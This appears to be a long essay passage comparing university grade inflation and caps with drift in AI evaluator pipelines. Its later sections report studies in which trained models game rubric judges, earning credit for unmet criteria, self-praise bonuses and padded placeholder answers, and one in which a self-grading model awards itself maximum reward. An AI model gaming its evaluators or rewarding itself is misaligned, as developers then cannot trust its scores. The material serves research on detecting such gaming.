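Morrill argues that publishing grades to students should eventually affect instructors too. Publishing grades raises δ, the response of enrolment to leniency, in the formula for an instructor's private pull, b = α − δγ. The spread of the pulls across a department is

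Var(b) = Var(α) + δ² Var(γ) − 2δ Cov(α, γ)

If the weight on evaluations (α) and the dislike of extra students (γ) are unrelated, the last term is zero and the spread grows with δ.

For example, two instructors might both have a net restraint of 1 and put a weight of 0.1 on evaluations. The first dislikes large classes (γ = 0.2) and the second wants more students (γ = −0.2). With δ = 1, the first gives 40% A's and the second gives 80%. If publication raises δ to 1.5, the first becomes stricter to keep students away and gives 30%, while the second becomes more lenient to attract them and gives 90%. The average stays at 60%, but grades now depend more on who taught the course.

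The result depends on α and γ being unrelated. If the instructors who most dislike large classes also worry most about evaluations, the last term works in the other direction, and a small rise in δ can narrow the spread. The average can also fall if most instructors want fewer students, or rise if most want more.

There is little evidence about the part of this prediction that concerns instructors. North Carolina State University publishes every section's grades and still has very large grade gaps between sections, but those gaps could have other causes. In *Putting grades in context*, Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman use a different model to show that publishing grade distributions can affect students' course choices in complex ways.

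In theory, printing median grades on transcripts works better, because it informs the people who judge the student. Dartmouth did this, as Cornell eventually did. Claybaugh writes that only the most dedicated students responded by taking more demanding courses. Students may have doubted that employers would use the medians properly, and the hiring experiment with inflated grades gives some reason for that doubt.

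### Limits at Princeton and Wellesley

Princeton and Wellesley limited the grades themselves. In 2004 Princeton set a target of no more than 35% A's in each department. The faculty abandoned it ten years later, after a committee found that it had acted as a quota and contributed to a competitive atmosphere, according to The Daily Princetonian (2026). Inside Higher Ed quotes Princeton's president agreeing that the targets "were undermining our goals rather than advancing them".

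In the autumn of 2004, Wellesley, a women's college near Boston, capped the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students at 3.33, or a B+. Instructors could exceed the cap if they wrote to the administration to explain why their students were unusually good.

Wellesley's limit on grades affected only some departments. The sciences and economics already graded below it, while most of the humanities and other social sciences graded above it. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) measures the policy's effects by comparing the two groups before and after the change.

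| Outcome | Change in departments that had to lower grades, relative to the others |
| --- | --- |
| Average grade | −0.17 points |
| Share of straight A's | −14 percentage points, from about 29% |
| Share of B+, B and B- | +17 percentage points |
| Share of C- and below | No clear change |
| Enrolment in courses under the limit | −18.6% |
| Number of students majoring in the department | About −30% |
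| Average rating of instructors, on a four-point scale | −0.11 |
| Students who "strongly recommend" the instructor | −5 percentage points |

Wellesley's limit worked as intended. Grades fell at once and spread out at the top, without a surge in very low marks. The share of students in these departments who graduated magna cum laude, the second-highest honour, fell from 20% to 16%. From spring 2006, the average grade in these departments rose slightly above the limit.

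The fall in ratings at Wellesley is probably better evidence that students punish strict grading than the weak correlations from Texas and Michigan, because Wellesley's rule lowered grades for reasons unrelated to teaching quality. Some students may have given lower ratings out of anger at the policy, though, so an instructor who became stricter alone might see a different effect.

The table makes the fall in enrolment look larger than it was for any one department, because a student who switches from English to economics lowers enrolment in one group and raises it in the other, changing the gap between them by two. As a check, the researchers looked at advanced courses, which the limit did not cover, and found no immediate change in enrolment. Few of the students who changed majors went into the sciences. Most seem to have moved between social sciences, with economics gaining the most.

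Grades in the affected departments fell more for some students than for others. They fell by 0.36 points for black students and by 0.30 points for the 5% of students with the lowest verbal SAT scores. Butcher and colleagues point out that we would expect this if compression had been hiding differences in achievement. If nearly everyone gets at least an A-, the student with the weakest A- has the most to lose when the standard rises. Wellesley could then direct its academic support to the departments where students needed it. But if pressure over grades made some students perform worse, the wider gap would be a harm caused by the policy.

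Wellesley's faculty later voted to lift the limit, Claybaugh reports. Wellesley Magazine's *Anti-grade-inflation policies come of age* says some of them had objected from the start that it infringed academic freedom and the norms of their disciplines. Students and recent graduates also worried about competing with people from colleges that had no limit, a situation Butcher and colleagues call "unilateral disarmament". They pointed to online job applications that automatically rejected anyone with a GPA below 3.5, without the allowance that an employer who understood Wellesley's policy could make.

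Instructors did not ignore either policy, whereas the Yale faculty seem to have ignored their data. At Wellesley, compliance created the opposition, because the departments that lowered their grades lost students to those that didn't have to.

### Harvard's cap on A's

In May 2026, Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to cap A's in undergraduate courses from the autumn of 2027. The chair of the committee that designed the cap called grade inflation "a collective-action problem" (Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*). Under a common limit, instructors don't have to become strict on their own.

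A course with n students may give at most 0.2n + 4 A's. The extra four matter a great deal in small classes:

| Students in the course | Most A's allowed | Share of the class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 50 | 14 | 28% |
| 150 | 34 | 23% |

Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences expects A's to settle at about a third of letter grades, which it describes as a return to roughly the 2010 level. The formula would produce that share if every course gave every A it was allowed and the average course had 30 students.

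The cap doesn't limit A-'s. If instructors gave A's to a third of students and A-'s to everyone else, the average grade would still be about 3.78. The median GPA at graduation is now 3.83, so the cap could separate the best students from the rest while barely lowering grades overall. Grades might then cluster at A- instead of A. Rinard, who voted for the cap, hopes to design exams that keep A's within the limit while giving everyone who does excellent work at least an A-.

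In a separate vote, the faculty decided 498 to 157 to award honours and prizes by average percentile rank instead of GPA. Each course will rank its students, and the College will average each student's ranks across courses. Harvard's *Revisions to Proposal for Updating Grading Policies* (2026) encourages instructors to send the registrar the scores behind letter grades, so that two students with the same grade can have different ranks. The ranks will not appear on transcripts.

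Instructors can avoid the cap by grading their course "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory", but the course then doesn't count towards honours. Students and faculty complained that this gave students no reason to do more than pass, so the committee proposed a third grade, "satisfactory-plus". It worried that instructors would come to give the new grade by default, so it wanted to forbid departments from requiring it. The faculty rejected the new grade by 364 votes to 292.

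In a survey by the Harvard Undergraduate Association, 85% of respondents opposed the cap. One concern is that limiting A's turns classmates into rivals. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* quotes Richard Thomas, a professor of classics, who fears "cut-throat competition" in classes of 20 or fewer, where students ought to learn together. Instructors may still give eight A's in a class of 20, so the pressure should be milder there than in a lecture, but many now give far more than eight in classes that size. Stephanie Burt, a professor of English who supported the cap, accepts that it will discourage collaboration in some courses but still thinks the cap is worthwhile.

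People disagree about how the cap will affect students' choice of courses. A student told GBH (2026) that she was glad to have taken a hard statistics class where she got her only B, and that a cap might make students more strategic. The committee expects them to become less so, because an A- will no longer be unusual. Both effects are plausible. A single A- will probably hurt a student less, but students who want an A will have a new reason to avoid strong classmates, and percentile ranks give the same incentive to students who want honours. Strategic students may start looking for weak classes instead of lenient instructors.

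Gans and Kominers object in *Informative Grading Requires Cross-Course Comparability* (2026) that a cap makes the meaning of a grade depend more on who else enrolled. Giving A's to a fixed share of students also doesn't keep the standard constant. Suppose scores in a large course have a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 10. If the top 20% get A's, the cut-off is about 83. If the next generation learns less and the mean falls to 70, the cut-off falls to about 78, but the share of A's stays the same, so no one can tell from the grades that the standard has dropped.

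The cap has begun to change courses before it takes effect. Claybaugh urged faculty to follow it in the autumn of 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'* (2026). Some performance classes are replacing what the Crimson calls "vibes-based" grading with more concrete measures, and others may drop letter grades. The Crimson's analysis of grading data suggests that the cap will affect smaller arts and humanities courses unevenly.

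Harvard has tried to avoid one of Wellesley's problems by explaining the policy on transcripts. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences describes a clear line between grades given before and after the change. A careful reader will know not to compare an A from 2026 with one from 2028, but an automatic GPA filter will treat them as equal. The faculty will review the policy after three years.

Harvard may find it easier to keep the cap if other universities adopt limits of their own. In April 2026, a Yale committee recommended an average grade of 3.0 "or some other college-wide standard", together with percentile ranks on transcripts. UCLA Faculty Association's *Will Harvard Continue to Lead the Charge?* (2026) reports that members of Harvard's committee said this would lower grades more than their own plan. They are right, because a Harvard course can meet the cap with an average near 3.78.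 But a limit on the average doesn't determine the spread of grades, and a course could reach 3.0 by giving half its students A's and the other half C's.

Yale's cap on A's was still a proposal in mid-November 2026, and critics there feared competition among students, as critics at Harvard did, according to The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026). Princeton, which had tried and abandoned a limit, had taken no public position by September, according to The Daily Princetonian's *While other schools weigh grading reforms, Princeton remains silent* (2026).

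### Comparing students through the courses they share

Caps and percentile ranks compare students with their classmates, so a student in the middle of a very strong class may rank below a weaker student in an easier one. Gans and Kominers asked when a university could correct for this by using whole transcripts.

Gans and Kominers prove that if courses vary enough in difficulty, no common set of grade cut-offs can rule out a weaker student getting a better grade than a stronger one. Suppose a student's score equals ability minus the difficulty of the course, and every course gives an A for 75 or more. A student with an ability of 90 scores 70 in a course with a difficulty of 20 and gets a B, while a student with an ability of 80 scores 80 in a course with a difficulty of 0 and gets an A.

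Suppose a third student takes both courses and scores 85 in the easy one and 65 in the hard one. The difference suggests that grades in the hard course run 20 points lower. Adding 20 to the first student's 70 gives 90, which correctly puts that student ahead of the one with 80. Two courses with no students in common can still be compared if a chain of other courses connects them. With enough overlap, a university can estimate an adjustment for every course and a score for every student, which the researchers call an "eigengrade".

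The method can't show why the hard course costs 20 points. If instructors also differ in strictness, a student's mark is

mark = ability − difficulty of the course − strictness of the grader

The third student's marks show only the sum of two effects, the difficulty of the material and the harshness of the grader. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *What Does A Grade Mean?*, conclude that ordinary letter grades can't separate the two when each course sets its own cut-offs. Separating them would require a common or externally anchored standard, such as an exam that both groups of students sit.

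This matters a great deal for detecting inflation, though not for ranking students, since the university should add back the 20 points in both cases. If every grader at a university becomes five points more lenient, all marks rise by five, but the differences between students and between courses stay the same, and so does the adjusted ranking. The method can't detect a shift that affects everyone, because it measures students relative to the average student.

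Students who take courses in successive years connect this year's grading to last year's, but an improvement in their marks isn't enough to show that the standard has fallen. Their marks could also improve because they have learned something.

Adjusting scores also requires some variation in grades. If everyone in a course gets an A, the grades don't show which students did better, so a university that waits too long to adopt the method may have little left to adjust. And if some students are better at chemistry and others at philosophy, the correct ranking depends on how the university decides to weigh the two.

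Still, if grades were adjusted accurately, students would have no reason to pick easy courses to improve their adjusted records. Instructors would then attract fewer students by grading leniently, although they would still face complaints and evaluations. Gans and Kominers also consider a rule that puts more downward pressure on a course's average grade the further it rises above a target, much as a central bank raises interest rates when inflation is too high. Unlike a cap on A's, this rule would let instructors decide how to spread grades within a course, but someone would still have to choose the target.

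### School exams and degrees in England

England has tried an external standard on a large scale. Exam boards write and mark the papers for GCSEs and for A-levels, which students applying to university usually take afterwards, at 18. Ofqual oversees where the boards set the grade boundaries.

Since the early 2010s, the boards have tied those boundaries to prior attainment. For A-levels, they look at the students' GCSE results, and for GCSEs they have used national tests from the end of primary school. If this year's students did about as well at the earlier stage as last year's, the boards expect about the same share to get each grade. Examiners then check scripts near the proposed boundaries. If a paper is unusually hard, the boundary falls, and if a stronger group of students takes the subject, more of them get A's. A cap like Harvard's would keep the share of A's the same in both cases.

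English universities set their own standards and appoint external examiners to check them, but these examiners come from other universities, and their norms may have shifted in the same way. According to the Office for Students, which regulates English higher education, the share of graduates with a first, the highest degree class, rose from about 16% in 2010–11 to just under 30% in 2018–19. Over roughly the same period, the share of A-level grades at A or above fell from about 27% to 25%.

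The exam boards' stable share of A's doesn't prove that their standard held, because their method is designed to produce that stability. If schools had greatly improved their A-level teaching, the method would have hidden much of the improvement. Ofqual's National Reference Test exists partly to catch such changes in GCSE English and maths. The universities' students may also have improved, but when the Office for Students tried to account for changes in students' entry qualifications, backgrounds and subjects since 2010–11, it left more than half of the firsts awarded in 2020–21 unexplained.

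The pandemic provided a better test, because the same schools lost the external standard and then got it back. The government cancelled exams in 2020 and 2021, and teachers decided the grades. Ofqual's figures for A-levels in England show what happened:

| Year | Basis of the grades | Share at A or above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Exams | 25.2% |
| 2020 | Teachers' judgment | 38.1% |
| 2021 | Teachers' judgment | 44.3% |
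| 2022 | Exams, with generous boundaries | 35.9% |
| 2023 | Exams, with boundaries close to normal | 26.5% |

The share of top grades rose by 19 percentage points in two years, while schools were closed for long periods and students were probably learning less. A rise of that size took about a decade at Harvard.

Teachers could have produced this rise without being dishonest. Imagine two students who each have an even chance of an A in an exam. On average, one of them will get it. A teacher grading them instead can reasonably decide that both are capable of an A, and nobody could show that either grade was wrong. Competition with other schools and pressure from parents may have added to the rise, but generosity in uncertain cases could account for a good part of it.

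Ofqual had expected the problem in 2020 and tried to correct it with a statistical model. Teachers ranked their students, and the model assigned grades based mainly on each school's earlier results. It lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had proposed and held the national share of grades at A or above to about 28%. Students protested, and within days the government and Ofqual gave them their teachers' grades wherever those were higher.

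The model probably got the national level roughly right, but it could not identify which students would have done well. A brilliant student at a school with poor past results might lose a deserved A. An external standard for a whole group can show that there are too many A's, but not which ones to take away, and students understandably want a reason based on their own work. When exams returned, each student's exam script provided that reason.

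Ofqual also chose to bring grades back down, aiming for results midway between those of 2019 and 2021 in the first year and close to those of 2019 in the second. Students accepted lower grades than the students just ahead of them had received, and within two years almost the entire rise was gone. American high schools, which had no regulator to lower their grades, were still about as lenient in 2024 as in 2020 by ACT's measure. At English universities, the share of firsts reached about 37% in 2020–21 and dropped to about 33% the next year, still above its level before the pandemic.

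England's method uses students' earlier results as a reference, and the pandemic damaged those too. Students who took A-levels in 2023 had received their GCSE grades from teachers in 2021. Taking those grades at face value would have made the group look unusually able and carried the leniency of 2021 into its A-levels. Students who took GCSEs in 2025 and 2026 had no primary school test results, because the government had cancelled the tests. A reference works only if the graders it checks can't influence it and someone keeps collecting it.

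### Which remedies restore ranking and which restore the level

The remedies differ in what they could repair even if everyone complied with them:

| Remedy | Ranking of students | Level of work behind a grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeals to instructors | Improves if they use more of the scale | May rise, but nothing holds it there |
| Course medians on transcripts | Improves if readers use them | Stays unknown |
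| Cap on A's | Improves at the top | Moves with the quality of the class |
| Limit on the average grade | Improves if grades spread out | Moves with the quality of the class |
| Percentile ranks | Improves within each course | Stays unknown |
| Adjustment through shared courses | Improves across courses | Stays unknown |
| Boundaries tied to prior attainment | Depends on the exam | Holds if students progress at the usual rate |
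| An unchanged test | Depends on the test | Can be measured directly |

Harvard's reforms therefore mainly restore the use of grades to rank students. For honours, prizes and graduate admissions, that may be most of what the university needs. Its committee also wants an A to mean "extraordinary distinction" again, but a cap on As can achieve that only as long as the top fifth of a class is extraordinary.

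To keep the standard steady over time as well, a university could repeat some old exam questions or have instructors regrade a few scripts from ten years ago. Testing organisations use statistical methods called equating to put different exams on the same scale. Such comparisons would be easier in introductory physics than in a literature seminar. Morrill notes that a common exam makes sections consistent but doesn't set the standard, so a department would still have to decide what an A requires. By regrading old scripts, it could at least see whether that decision had changed.

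A limit also seems to last longer when the people it constrains can't lose out to others who ignore it. Wellesley's strict departments competed with departments that had no need to change, and its graduates competed with those of other colleges. An English school can't offer easier A-levels than another school, because schools don't set the grade boundaries.

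## What the case predicts for pipelines of AI judges

AI developers usually control the standards their systems have to meet. They choose the judge, write its instructions and decide when to replace it. This makes an evaluator pipeline more like an American university than an English exam board, since an English school can't make its A-levels easier.

### Matching the parts

Laufer and colleagues came close to this comparison in 2023, when they used grade inflation as an example in a model meant partly for algorithmic evaluation. The model has three parties: the subject, the evaluator and society. An inflated A benefits the student and the university but not society. When a job applicant lies to get through an interview, neither the employer nor society benefits, so the employer has a reason to catch the lie. An AI developer is normally in the employer's position, since it gains nothing from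 training on scores that can be high for bad answers. But if high scores help to sell the model, the developer's position is more like the university's.

Several researchers use the term "grade inflation" for AI. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, apply it to models that learn to raise the grades they give themselves. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) applies it to AI reviewers that rate scientific papers too highly. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) applies it to an AI auditor that rounds its scores up past the threshold for acceptance. Reviewers and auditors whose scores are too high at a single point in time show what Tyner and Gershenson call static inflation, which need not involve drift. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, borrows more from education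 by checking LLM judges for the faults that testing organisations look for in human raters.

The following table and the six predictions after it are inferences from the evidence on grades, not results that these researchers established.

| In a university | In an evaluator pipeline | Where the match is loose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student | Model being trained | Training changes the model directly, while students decide how to study |
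| Instructor | LLM judge | A judge gains nothing from leniency unless the developer's set-up rewards it |
| Course evaluations and enrolment | Whatever selects or retrains the judge | The developer can change what this rewards |
| Colleagues' usual grades | The previous judge's verdicts | Developers can train a new judge directly on these |
| Employer | Whoever relies on the score | This is often the developer, who also chose the judge |

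### Scores will rise while an outside reference does not

The best evidence of grade inflation comes from Denning and colleagues, who found that course grades rose among students with the same score on an identical exam. If AI judges follow the same pattern, training a model against a judge will raise that judge's scores more than it raises the scores that people, or a separate reference judge, give the same answers. If both sets of scores rise equally, the model has improved and the prediction fails.

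Scores can inflate even when a judge's standard stays fixed, because a model trained against that judge can get better at producing what the judge rewards without getting better at the task. Similarly, the students in Chirikov's study could hand in better essays without learning more.

An estimate of what scores should be is a weaker reference than an identical exam. According to the Office for Students' *Proportion of first class degrees falls for third consecutive year*, the regulator's statistical model predicted that 17.7% of English graduates would get firsts in 2023–24, but 28.8% did. The regulator accepts that better teaching may explain some of the gap. In Times Higher Education's *Rise in firsts at some English providers ‘unexplained’, warns OfS*, Robertas Zubrickas, an economist at the University of Bath, objects that changes in the mix of students could also produce a rise in firsts.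 Developers would face similar objections if they used a model's size or training data to estimate how well it should perform, so it is safer to have people score a sample of its answers.

### Checks of single verdicts will find little wrong

The Higher Education Academy's *A review of external examining arrangements across the UK* (2015) surveyed 602 external examiners, who check standards at British universities, and senior quality officers at 98 institutions. Of the examiners, 88% said the system was fit for purpose, as did 97% of the officers. Yet 40% of the officers said that in the previous five years their institution had changed its rules for turning marks into degree classes so that its students would not lose out to those at similar institutions. Most said these changes could improve results. The review describes this upward push as largely outside what external examiners consider.

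A small change in these rules can matter a lot. Suppose a student has marks of 72, 71, 70, 68 and 60, and a first-class degree requires an average of 70. The student's average is 68.2, but it rises to 70.25 if the university drops the lowest mark. An examiner who checks all five marks will find nothing wrong, because the marks haven't changed.

The Office for Students criticises this practice in *OfS reports on the potentially inflationary effect of degree classification algorithms*, along with the practice of calculating a degree class in several ways and using the best result. It found that two universities had breached its conditions by introducing rules that would have produced more degrees in the higher classes, but it did not dispute any individual student's degree.

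AI developers also combine verdicts, for example from separate criteria or from several runs of the same judge. If a new version of the pipeline reports the highest score from three runs instead of their average, scores will rise even if the judge hasn't changed. More generally, an auditor who compares single verdicts with the judge's current instructions will probably agree with most of them even after the standard has changed.

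### Scores will bunch at the top and stop ranking

A judge that scores answers from 1 to 10 can run out of higher scores to give, as Harvard has with grades. If a pass/fail judge passes 86% of items, two of its verdicts picked at random will differ about 24% of the time. At a 97% pass rate, which a judge in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reached during training, they will differ only about 6% of the time.

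Bunched scores should also slow learning. Many training methods reinforce an answer only to the extent that it scores above the average of other recent answers. If nearly every answer gets a 10, an excellent one scores barely higher than a good one, and the model has little to learn from the difference, much as a student who is sure of an A has little reason to work harder.

### Judges will keep agreeing, and enforcing agreement will not restore the level

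In Morrill's model, penalizing instructors for deviating from the department's average grade brings their grades closer together but leaves the average where it was. If AI judges behave similarly, training them to match each other will make their scores more consistent without correcting a shift they share.

British external examining shows how outside checkers can share the norms of the people they check. The Higher Education Academy found that universities tend to recruit examiners from similar institutions, and Bloxham and Price, in *External examining*, challenge the assumption that examiners hold a common standard. Checkers can even push grades up. Durham University explains in *Office for Students degree classification data* (2026) that around 2010–11 its external examiners said it could award more firsts. Durham may have been too strict, but examiners who judged it by what other universities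 were awarding would have given the same advice even if it wasn't.

Graders also appear to agree more once they reach the top of the scale. Morrill shows that the observed spread of grades then understates how much instructors' incentives differ. For example, if two instructors each have a net restraint of 1 but have pulls towards leniency of 0.6 and 0.9, the formula predicts 110% and 140% A's. Both can only give 100%, so they look identical. Two AI judges that pass everything will likewise agree perfectly, even if one is more lenient than the other.

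*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, calls a similar risk "meta-evaluation drift". When AI judges evaluate other AI judges without an outside check, their verdicts can become consistent with each other while moving away from human judgment.

### Relative limits will restore ranking, and only an outside reference will restore the level

Harvard's cap on A's will separate the top students in a class, but the work needed for an A will still rise and fall with the quality of the class. A developer can impose a similar limit by having the judge pass only the best fifth of answers or choose the better of two. This should restore the ranking of answers. The AI reviewers in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* inflated much less when they compared papers than when they rated them one at a time.

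But comparisons alone can't show whether answers are good enough. Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn the results of many comparisons into a number for each competitor. The predicted chance that A beats B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding 100 to both does not change it. If all the models in a comparison get worse by the same amount, their ratings will not show it. Gans and Kominers's adjusted grades have the same limitation.

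Developers could fix this by including some old answers in the comparisons. If people have already scored those answers, the ratings will show roughly where new answers stand on the human scale, as long as the judge can still tell which answers are better.

### Drift will follow the pressure, in either direction

Grades don't always drift upward. At the University of Kentucky, they fell in courses that were in high demand. A developer's standards should become more lenient if it keeps the judges that approve of its model, and harsher if it keeps the judges that find the most faults. Newness alone shouldn't make a judge more lenient or harsher, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports no consistent direction.

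This prediction could fit any result unless someone identifies the pressure beforehand. Morrill suggests using grades alone to detect unbalanced pressure, by comparing the number of sections where everyone gets an A with the number where nobody does. A developer with many versions of a judge could likewise compare how many pass every answer with how many pass none. But the test relies on Morrill's simplifying assumption that half of students should get A's. If 90% of answers deserve to pass, more judges will pass everything than pass nothing, even when the pressures balance.

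### How far a chain of judges could drift

The formula for how last year's grades become this year's standard can also describe a series of AI judges. The weight a is now the influence of an outside reference, such as a set of human-scored answers, on each new judge. The previous judge's verdicts have the remaining weight, 1 − a, and p is the push towards leniency or harshness at each replacement. As before, the drift stops at a distance of p/a from the original standard.

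Suppose the original judge passes half of a frozen set of answers, and each replacement adds a push of one percentage point. If a is 0.1, the pass rate levels off at 60%. If a is 0.02, it keeps approaching 100%, and if a is zero, it reaches 100% after 50 replacements. If a is 0.1 and the push is one point in the other direction, the pass rate would fall to 40%.

The formula also implies that each rise is 1 − a times the one before. If the pass rate on the frozen set goes up by 2 points, then 1.8, then 1.62, a is 0.1 and the pass rate will level off 20 points above the original standard. Developers who store their old judges could therefore estimate, while the drift is still small, how far it will go. Real measurements would be noisier, and the push might change from one replacement to the next.

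An outside reference doesn't by itself make *a* larger than zero. Ofqual, for instance, has not yet acted on the fall in English that its own test showed. A frozen set of answers will keep the standard constant only if developers correct the judge when its scores on that set change.

### Differences that change the predictions

A frozen AI judge has no career that depends on good evaluations, which removes the main incentive behind lenient grading. Its standard also can't drift, because nobody is changing it. This weakens the prediction that standards will drift in the direction of the pressure on them, at least until the developer replaces the judge. Scores can still rise faster than quality, because the model being graded can change even if the judge doesn't.

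When developers replace a judge, their choice can create a pressure toward leniency that the judge itself lacks. Suppose the pass rates of ten candidate judges have a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the developer picks the judge that passes the most answers, its pass rate will on average be nearly eight points higher than a typical candidate's. Picking the judge that best matches human scores would avoid this.

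A model that grades itself has a stake in the result. Africa and Ting prove that if it can always award itself the maximum reward, doing so beats honest work. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and honest work earns at most 0.7. Each step of honest work loses the model at least 0.3 compared with giving itself a 1, and it can't make up the loss later because no reward exceeds 1. This strengthens the prediction that scores will rise without better work, though universities don't let students set their own grades in this way.

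Training can exploit a judge's errors more thoroughly than students can exploit lenient courses, because it can try a huge number of answers and reinforce whatever scores well. Even picking the highest-scoring answer from a batch favours answers that the judge overrates. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and the two vary equally. The highest-scoring of 100 answers will, on average, score about 3.5 standard deviations of true quality above the mean, but only half of that lead will be real. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers therefore overstates its accuracy on the answers that training selects.

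This strengthens the prediction that scores will rise faster than an outside reference but weakens the prediction that single checks will find little wrong. Some errors should be obvious to a careful reader, as when judges in *MetaRubric* (2026) gave credit for content missing from the answer. Other cases will look more like grade inflation, because each verdict may be defensible by the standard the judge was using. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when a judge with a detailed scoring guide disagreed with one without it, the judge with the guide usually preferred the trained model and the other usually preferred the original.

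**Developers can rescore old answers at any time.** Universities rarely regrade old exams, but a developer can run the old judge and the new one on the same answers in an afternoon. A single check may still miss drift, but developers would be able to detect it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* recommends testing a new judge on a frozen set of answers before using it. If the new judge only scores higher or lower overall, developers can adjust its scores, but if it also ranks the answers differently, they need to rescore the old work. Keeping the frozen set makes it easier to restore the earlier standard, as long as nobody trains the judge or the model on those answers.

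**Copies of one judge share its faults.** A student's transcript combines the opinions of perhaps thirty instructors, whose individual errors partly cancel out. If n graders have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of r between any two of them, the variance of their average error is

σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

Averaging ten independent graders reduces the variance to 0.1σ², but if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 0.82σ². *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that asking one judge repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated. Correlated errors strengthen the prediction that judges will agree without being right. The model being trained also gains more from each flaw it finds in its judge, because it can exploit the flaw in every answer, while a student who finds a lenient professor gains in only one course.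 However, using one judge for everything removes the differences between graders that Morrill considers at least as harmful as inflation.

**Retraining can take days.** A university that replaced its standard once a year would need 50 years to make 50 replacements, but a developer that retrained its judge every week would need less than one. Under the formula, faster retraining doesn't change where the drift stops, but it leaves less time to notice it. Correction can also be faster. England took two years to bring A-level grades back down after the pandemic, whereas a developer can restore an old judge almost immediately. But any models trained on the inflated scores will keep what they learned until the developer retrains them too.

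## Scores that rise when AI systems are trained against a judge

In 2026, several research groups trained models against AI judges and also measured the answers in a second way that was not used in training. Their results bear on three of the predictions: that scores will rise while an outside reference does not, that checks of single verdicts will find little wrong, and that scores will bunch at the top.

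### How a score becomes a reward

Most of these experiments use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading answers to a particular question. One criterion might be whether a medical answer mentions a certain side effect. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the share met, with important criteria counting for more.

The model in training writes a group of answers to the same question, often 16. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), each answer then gets an advantage:

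advantage = (score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For example, if four answers score 5, 4, 4 and 3, their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. This repeats for hundreds of steps, with the judge's score as the only measure of quality.

These scores come from the training judge, which has to be cheap because it scores every answer. A reference judge, which is usually stronger, occasionally scores a sample of answers, and its scores never affect the training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a reference judge that cost 20 times as much as the training judge for the same amount of text.

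### When two judges diverge

Yang and colleagues trained a model on medical questions for 600 steps. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a separate reference judge scored its answers to a different set of hard medical questions. Both scores rose until around step 240, when the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall. The training judge's score kept rising and reached 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. In a similar experiment with science questions, the reference judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

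Yang and colleagues look at the direction of the two curves rather than the size of the gap between them, because a gap may simply mean that the training judge is lenient or the reference judge harsh. If a judge adds ten points to every answer's score, its curve will be ten points too high throughout but will still rise and fall with the other judge's, so a fixed bias can't make one curve rise while the other falls.

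The argument also holds for a judge that makes mistakes at a fixed rate. Suppose a judge credits every criterion that an answer meets and 40% of those it doesn't. If the true share of criteria met falls from 31% to 28%, the judge's score falls too, from 58.6% to 56.8%. The score could rise only if the judge credited a larger share of unmet criteria than before. If nobody has changed the judge, the answers must have changed in a way that causes it to make more mistakes.

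A judge with a fixed preference can therefore still produce diverging curves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by giving a 0.5 bonus to every answer with a certain irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. If the share of answers with the feature grows from 10% to 90%, the average bonus grows from 0.05 to 0.45, although the rule stays the same. In six of their eight experiments, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it levelled off or fell. In the other two, the model never learned to exploit the bonus, perhaps because the feature was too rare in that kind of answer for training to find it.

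Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the test has a weakness, because the reference judge's errors might also change as the answers change, for instance if it marks down a new style. They therefore examined the late answers, which consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. On science questions, every late answer ran to the maximum length. The answers probably did get worse.

These results support the prediction that scores will rise while an outside reference does not. The reference score actually fell, which is worse than the prediction required. Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by ignoring a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no criterion earned a reward every time. With about half the criteria left out, the reference score late in training was 2 points higher on medical questions and 7 points higher on science questions, but the science score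 still fell 16 points from its peak.

### Credit for criteria that answers don't meet

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two reasons a training judge's scores can rise without the answers improving. The judge may credit answers for criteria they don't meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

The researchers trained a model separately on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions, in each case once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They compared both judges with a panel of three leading models from different companies, which applied the same rubrics to the same answers. On answers the model gave before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% of the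 criteria in both subjects.

Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They calculated the share of these credits that all three panel members rejected, giving more weight to important criteria.

| Training judge | Subject | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
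| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

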